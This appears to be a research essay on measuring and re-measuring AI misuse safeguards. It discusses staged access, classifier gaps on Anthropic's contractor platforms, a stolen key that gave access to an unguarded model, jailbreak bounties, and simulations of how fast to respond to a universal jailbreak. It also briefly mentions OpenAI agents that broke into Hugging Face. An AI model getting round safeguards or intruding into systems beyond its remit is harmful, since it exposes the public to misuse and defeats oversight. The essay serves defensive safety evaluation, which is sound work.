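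These testers can provide good evidence about benefits. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company and Daybreak partner, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to do in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose which testimonials to publish, so this one may not be typical, but a fuller survey of testers could show how much the model helps defenders. Testers can also report when the model refuses legitimate work or acts outside its instructions. Those findings should apply fairly well to other defenders who do similar work.

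Vetted organisations provide much weaker evidence about misuse by the wider public than about misuse by similar organisations, because OpenAI chose them for being unlikely to misuse the model. Suppose 200 vetted organisations used Astra for several months and none misused it. OpenAI could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of similar organisations would misuse it in a similar period. The result would set no upper limit on the misuse rate among people who would have failed the vetting, and reweighting can't help because the test included nobody like them.

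Each stage also admits a different group. Government agencies and power grid operators are harder to impersonate than freelance security researchers, so a clean record among the agencies and operators doesn't show that vetting will work for freelancers. Testing the next stage directly would give better evidence. A red team could attack the version that Blue users would receive, and the developer could pay people to apply with false credentials and count how many got in.

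OpenAI's refusal figures for Astra also don't establish whether measured safeguard effectiveness carries over to different users. In one cyber evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, a clear improvement on that set of requests. But in the Daybreak test, Sol failed to complete 98.5% of requests, far more than the 59% it refused in the cyber evaluation. The two sets evidently contain different kinds of request, and people who get access in a later stage may send a third kind.

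### Eleven months without biology classifiers

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic mistakenly left its biology classifiers off on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models to help train them. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed this in an August 2026 risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes in detail.

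The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic deliberately exempts some users. In 2025, it said that it vetted them manually, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. The contractors got the same freedom without these checks. Outside vendors had screened them, but Anthropic concedes in its report that many vendors could not have stopped even the less sophisticated threat actors it worries about, and that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

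After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

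The conclusion is probably right, but staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts from red-teaming exercises. This is a weakness in the review because a threat actor who wanted to ask dangerous questions without attracting attention would have had good reason to seek red-teaming work, a route Anthropic's report mentions. If none of the 30 showed misuse, as many as 34 of the 378 still could have, at the 95% confidence level. Reading the other 348 would have taken far less effort than the original search.

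The classifiers were off for 50,000 people for most of a year, apparently without harm, but this is weak evidence that they were unnecessary because very few people want to make a biological weapon. If 1 person in 100,000 would try, there is about a 61% chance that a group of 50,000 would include no such person, but a public of 100 million would include about 1,000.

The contractors also weren't told that the classifiers were off. The gap raised the formula's success rate for people already on the platforms, but it gave outsiders little reason to join them. A public decision to remove the classifiers could have attracted many more attempts, and we can't tell from the contractors' record how many.

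The Next Web reports a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biology classifiers that could block their requests. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

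Anthropic now believes it is more likely that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about, and it has raised its assessment of the chemical and biological risk in February from "very low" to "low". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and suggests that someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may have bypassed them entirely instead of finding a jailbreak. If a safeguard stops 99% of the attempts that reach it, but 1% of all attempts take a route where it isn't running and nothing else stops them, about 2% of all attempts get through, twice what a test of the safeguard alone would suggest.

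## How and when to measure again

When a developer tests its safeguard again after a year, it has usually changed the safeguard, and the attackers have changed too. Comparing the new attack success rate with the old one then mixes up the two changes. Suppose a developer could test all four combinations (the numbers are invented):

| | Last year's attackers | This year's attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Old safeguard | 5% | 20% |
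| New safeguard | 3% | 15% |

The developer's new safeguard is better than the old one against both groups of attackers. It cuts the success rate of last year's attackers by 40% and that of this year's by 25%. The published figure would still triple, from 5% last year to 15% this year, because the attackers improved. It would have reached 20% if the developer had kept the old safeguard.

The published figures could also be 5% and 15% if the new safeguard were worse. For example, last year's attackers might succeed 8% of the time against the new safeguard, and this year's attackers might succeed 10% of the time against the old one. The developer can't tell these cases apart unless it tests at least one of the other two combinations.

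### A fixed set and a refreshed set

A developer should keep a fixed set of attacks to compare safeguards, and regularly refresh a second set to estimate the current risk.

In May 2025, Anthropic replayed a fixed set of attacks from an earlier bounty programme. Its previous classifiers blocked 93.1% of the attacks and its new classifiers blocked 98.3%, so the share that got through fell by about 75%. This is good evidence that the new classifiers were better against those attacks, but it doesn't show how often attackers with newer methods would have succeeded.

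Replaying the same attacks on both safeguards also reduces the number of attacks needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of attacks that succeed from 5% to 3%, a developer would need about 1,500 separate attacks on each safeguard. If it runs the same attacks on both, about 590 could be enough, assuming that 2.5% of all the attacks get past only the old safeguard and 0.5% get past only the new one.

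A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful once a developer trains its safeguards on them, so the developer should keep some out of training. If the set contains only attacks that beat the old safeguard, the comparison will also be biased. The old safeguard would block none of them, so a new one would look better even if it only made different mistakes.

The refreshed set of attacks should come from recent attackers, some of whom should attack the old safeguard directly. An attack designed to beat the new safeguard may fail against the old one, so replaying it there could make the old safeguard look stronger than it is.

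OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 had both parts, a replay of old contest attacks and fresh attacks by its automated attacker.

Repeated tests by one organisation can hold the attackers roughly constant. For example, UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes a 40-fold rise in the time the AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's testers probably got better between the tests, which would mean the safeguards improved by more than the 40-fold rise suggests.

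### Ways to keep the measurement current

Developers have several ways to learn about new attackers and methods, and each leaves some of them out.

Continuous red-teaming, which Clymer and colleagues recommend, avoids long gaps in which a developer has to guess how well its safeguards are working. But testers who stay for months learn the system, so they may get faster because of their experience and not because a safeguard has weakened. They may also get the same harmful requests again and already know the answers, so they can recognise a correct one more easily than a novice could.

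Bounties reach people a developer would not have thought to hire. In July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. However, a month without reports could mean that the safeguards are strong or that nobody was trying. In 2025, Anthropic planned to count the active testers in its bounty programme, which helps to distinguish these cases. Recording the hours they spent would help more, since two reports from 100 hours are much more worrying than two from 10,000.

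Anthropic also planned to run its monitoring classifiers, which look for jailbreaks in past conversations, on the systems that bounty participants attack. This addresses a gap in usage logs, which don't show how many attempts the monitoring missed. If participants prove that they broke through 50 times and the monitoring flagged 45 of those breaches, it caught 90%. The rate could be lower for people attempting real misuse, because they have more reason to hide.

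Rotating testers brings in new ideas, but a change in results might then reflect the new testers' skill rather than the change in safeguard. A developer can separate these effects by randomly assigning each new tester to the old or new safeguard and keeping some of the previous testers for comparison.

Collecting bypasses that already circulate shows what someone unskilled at finding them could use. In 2025, Anthropic paid outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. Anthropic also says it strengthened its safeguards using what it learned from each misuse operation described in its September 2026 report. Neither monitoring nor studying detected misuse would reveal a jailbreak that a small group keeps to itself and uses undetected.

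Staged rollouts let a developer observe real users before everyone has access. But the early users are often vetted organisations that differ from later users, as in OpenAI's release of Astra. If the developer chooses early users at random instead, a small group may not include anyone attempting misuse.

### Why randomised trials are difficult

In principle, a developer could randomly give half its users the new safeguard and compare how often misuse succeeds in each half. This would balance the attackers' skill and persistence between the groups, even if the developer couldn't measure either.

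Measuring again is hard mainly because misuse is rare. If 1 user in 100,000 makes an attempt, getting two groups of 1,500 attempts would take 300 million users. Even then, the developer would have only an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 5% to 3%, provided it could tell which attempts succeeded.

Bypasses also spread between groups. Suppose someone in the group with the old safeguard finds a bypass that works on both safeguards and publishes it. Success rates then rise in both groups, and the trial may show no difference. But if everyone had been given the new safeguard, perhaps nobody would have found the bypass. In that case, the trial underestimates the benefit of giving everyone the new safeguard.

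People with several accounts could cause the opposite error if they notice which account has weaker blocking and make their serious attempts there. The developer would then see more successes in the group with weaker blocking, partly because attempts had moved there. Separating the groups by country might reduce this problem, but people can easily share jailbreaks across borders.

A randomised trial also raises an ethical problem, because the developer would knowingly leave half its users with a safeguard it believes is worse. These objections apply much less to testing how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests. Such requests are common, and users have little reason to share ways of getting them answered, so a randomised trial should work well there.

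### One month to respond

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer follows three policies that connect its measurements to decisions:

1. It tests the assistant's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before release, and releases it only if the estimated risk is below a threshold.
2. It keeps testing the safeguards while the assistant is in use.
3. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, it strengthens the safeguards within one month or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

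They call the one-month limit arbitrary and say a developer should set it to however long it conservatively expects to need. They also recommend practising the response before release.

To see whether a month is fast enough, they simulate a sudden universal jailbreak. Misuse attempts start at random times, and on a chosen day the safeguards stop working for everyone. People partway through an attempt keep their progress. The simulation calculates how long that progress would have taken with an unguarded assistant, and these people continue from there at the unguarded speed. Averaging many runs gives the yearly rate of harm before and after the jailbreak.

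In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because people need time to benefit from the jailbreak, so a developer that responds within one month does so well before the threshold is crossed. Clymer and colleagues warn that a month would be too slow if someone with a universal jailbreak could cause large-scale harm within days. The earlier example, in which an attempter was equally likely to succeed on any day of useful work, has no such delay. With four days of evasion per day of useful work, removing the safeguards would immediately raise the number of successes per day fivefold.

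The paper's pseudo-code for the simulation also mistakenly double-counts the progress people made before the jailbreak. Someone with a 5% chance of success when the jailbreak appeared would jump to 10% at once. If the code behind the published graph has the same mistake, the graph overstates the risk, and the true delay would be longer than three months.

### If the jailbreak attracts more attempts

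The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people start an attempt. That assumption seems unlikely to hold for a widely publicised jailbreak, and a simplified version of the calculation shows how much a change could matter.

I assume that the lengths of attempts are exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 days. An attempt's chance of success grows in proportion to the time spent on it, and grows five times as fast without safeguards. I set the risk threshold so that, with no extra attempts, the risk crosses it on day 90, as in the published simulation. Any extra attempts begin at a steady rate from the day the jailbreak appears.

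| Rate of new attempts after the jailbreak | Days until risk crosses the threshold | Risk on day 30, as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90 | 60% |
| Tripled | 48 | 71% |
| Ten times higher | 27 | 110% |

Tripling the rate of attempts nearly halves the time available, but a response within a month would still be fast enough. The newcomers add fairly little risk in the first month because they are starting from nothing. People who had already prepared, or had given up partway through an earlier attempt, would add risk sooner.

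The developer's month to correct a jailbreak begins only when it identifies the problem. If the rate of attempts stays the same, the developer can take up to 60 days to notice the jailbreak and still correct it before day 90. If the rate triples, the developer has only 18 days to notice. If the rate rises tenfold, the correction would come too late even if the developer noticed the jailbreak immediately.

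Correcting the problem also doesn't undo the help people have already received. If the developer restores its safeguards on day 30 and the rate of attempts hasn't changed, the added risk takes about 70 more days to fall by half. If the developer never corrects the problem, the risk eventually levels off at about 1.5 times the threshold with the original rate of attempts, and about 4.4 times with the tripled rate.

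A developer that wants to keep the one-month limit should therefore run the simulation with several rates of attempts. Clymer and colleagues' assumption is reasonable for a jailbreak that only a few people know about, but a developer is likely to take longest to notice that kind.

### Rapid response in practice

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness might require new defences that took weeks or months. Its choice of response would depend on how widely known the jailbreak was, how well it preserved the model's abilities, what a fix would cost and how the fix would affect legitimate users.

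Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, plus one or two hours for evaluation, but Anthropic said deploying it could take days more. These times fit easily within a month. If a fix took several months, Clymer and colleagues' policies would require the developer to restrict access when the risk would otherwise exceed the threshold.

Retraining can also make a classifier block more harmless questions. In Anthropic's experiment with retraining on variations of earlier attacks, false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably fix this. A developer that retrains often should still measure false positives each time, because several small increases could add up.

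Measuring how well patches work is difficult if testers rarely find jailbreaks, since each one is only one example. Clymer and colleagues suggest editing each jailbreak into many variations and giving them to different testers. The developer can then count how many testers still get answers after the patch. This gives a steadier estimate for that jailbreak and similar ones, but the variations all come from one idea, so the result may not apply to the next jailbreak.

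### What triggers a new test

A developer should reassess safeguards regularly, as is standard advice, but also needs to know which events should prompt an earlier test. In 2025, Anthropic committed to reassessing its safeguards at least once a year and watching in the meantime for certain changes, including changes in the number of potential threat actors and in the availability and price of universal jailbreaks. If a change could materially weaken its case for the safeguards, Anthropic would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

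Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, which must discuss how effective the safeguards are and how they have changed. Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports in two circumstances:

- It publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
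- It determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automating research.

Neither circumstance concerns attackers, so this rule would not require a new public analysis if the number of people attempting misuse tripled while the models stayed the same. But Anthropic says it will keep assessing jailbreaks through red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence, so it could notice the change and respond without publishing anything. It adds that it can't guarantee results against "continually adaptive attackers".

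Scheduled tests alone would be too slow to catch the kind of jailbreak in the simulation. If a jailbreak appeared on a random day and a developer tested only every six months, the developer would have about a one-in-three chance of noticing it within 60 days and a one-in-ten chance within 18 days. With a test every three months, the chances would be about two in three and one in five.

Published figures are older still. Anthropic released its latest Risk Report on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), but thezvi notes that it covers events only up to 15 July. Anthropic announced its relaxed biology classifier for Fable 5 after that cutoff, on 7 August. The first Risk Report that has to cover the change is due between mid-November and mid-February.

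An incident and a new model are also good reasons to measure again, and OpenAI has recently run tests after both. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it tested whether its production safeguards would have stopped them. When it had a new model, Astra, it repeated an earlier test with decoy targets. But developers who wait for an incident learn that attackers have changed only after harm is done.

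Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* counts harm from both stolen and deployed models as misuse. A theft would give new people access to the model, and they could run it without Google's account bans or external classifiers. Google would then have to reassess the risk even if it had not changed the model or the safeguards.

A developer's original safety claim may also not cover a different kind of attacker. The ailabwatch post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. It describes the concern as help for extremists, not for states. If a developer tests its safeguards against individual extremists and then finds a state-backed team using its model, it needs a new test with much stronger attackers.

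The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for continuous assessment of serious risks before and after a model goes on the market, and for regular updates as model capabilities improve. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must carry out the full risk process for major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. A change in attackers is not a deployment decision, but a company that assesses risk continuously should still take it into account.

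Companies can also write their own, more specific triggers. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for companies following the Code, with sections on safeguard effectiveness and monitoring after release. A later version includes a section for events that trigger a reassessment of the company's framework, where a company could list changes in attackers.

The table compares the triggers in these commitments with an older AI Security Institute list of developments that affect when the institute tests.

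| Event | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A new or much more capable model | Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 commitments, and the EU Code as CSET describes it |
| A new product or form of access | Anthropic's 2025 commitments |
| A new way around safeguards | Anthropic's 2025 commitments and the AI Security Institute's list |
| More potential attackers | Anthropic's 2025 commitments |

None of these explicitly includes a rise in attackers' skill or persistence, although Anthropic's 2025 commitment to consider changes in its threat model could cover one. Developers could watch for signs of such a rise, such as trained biologists among the users they ban or people who keep trying for longer after a refusal.

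It would also be useful for a developer to measure again when a competitor strengthens its safeguards. People the competitor now blocks may move to the developer's system, which could raise the developer's risk even though its own model and safeguards haven't changed. A developer that measures again only after its own releases would miss this.

Written triggers may soon matter more because new laws increasingly use companies' safety frameworks to hold them to account (*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). But outsiders have trouble checking whether companies keep these commitments, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, a summary of an international report on AI safety.

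Even the company can miss a failure. In May 2025, Anthropic said it was continually testing whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products. Yet it took almost a year to find the gap on its contractor platforms that The Next Web described, perhaps because it did not count those platforms as products.
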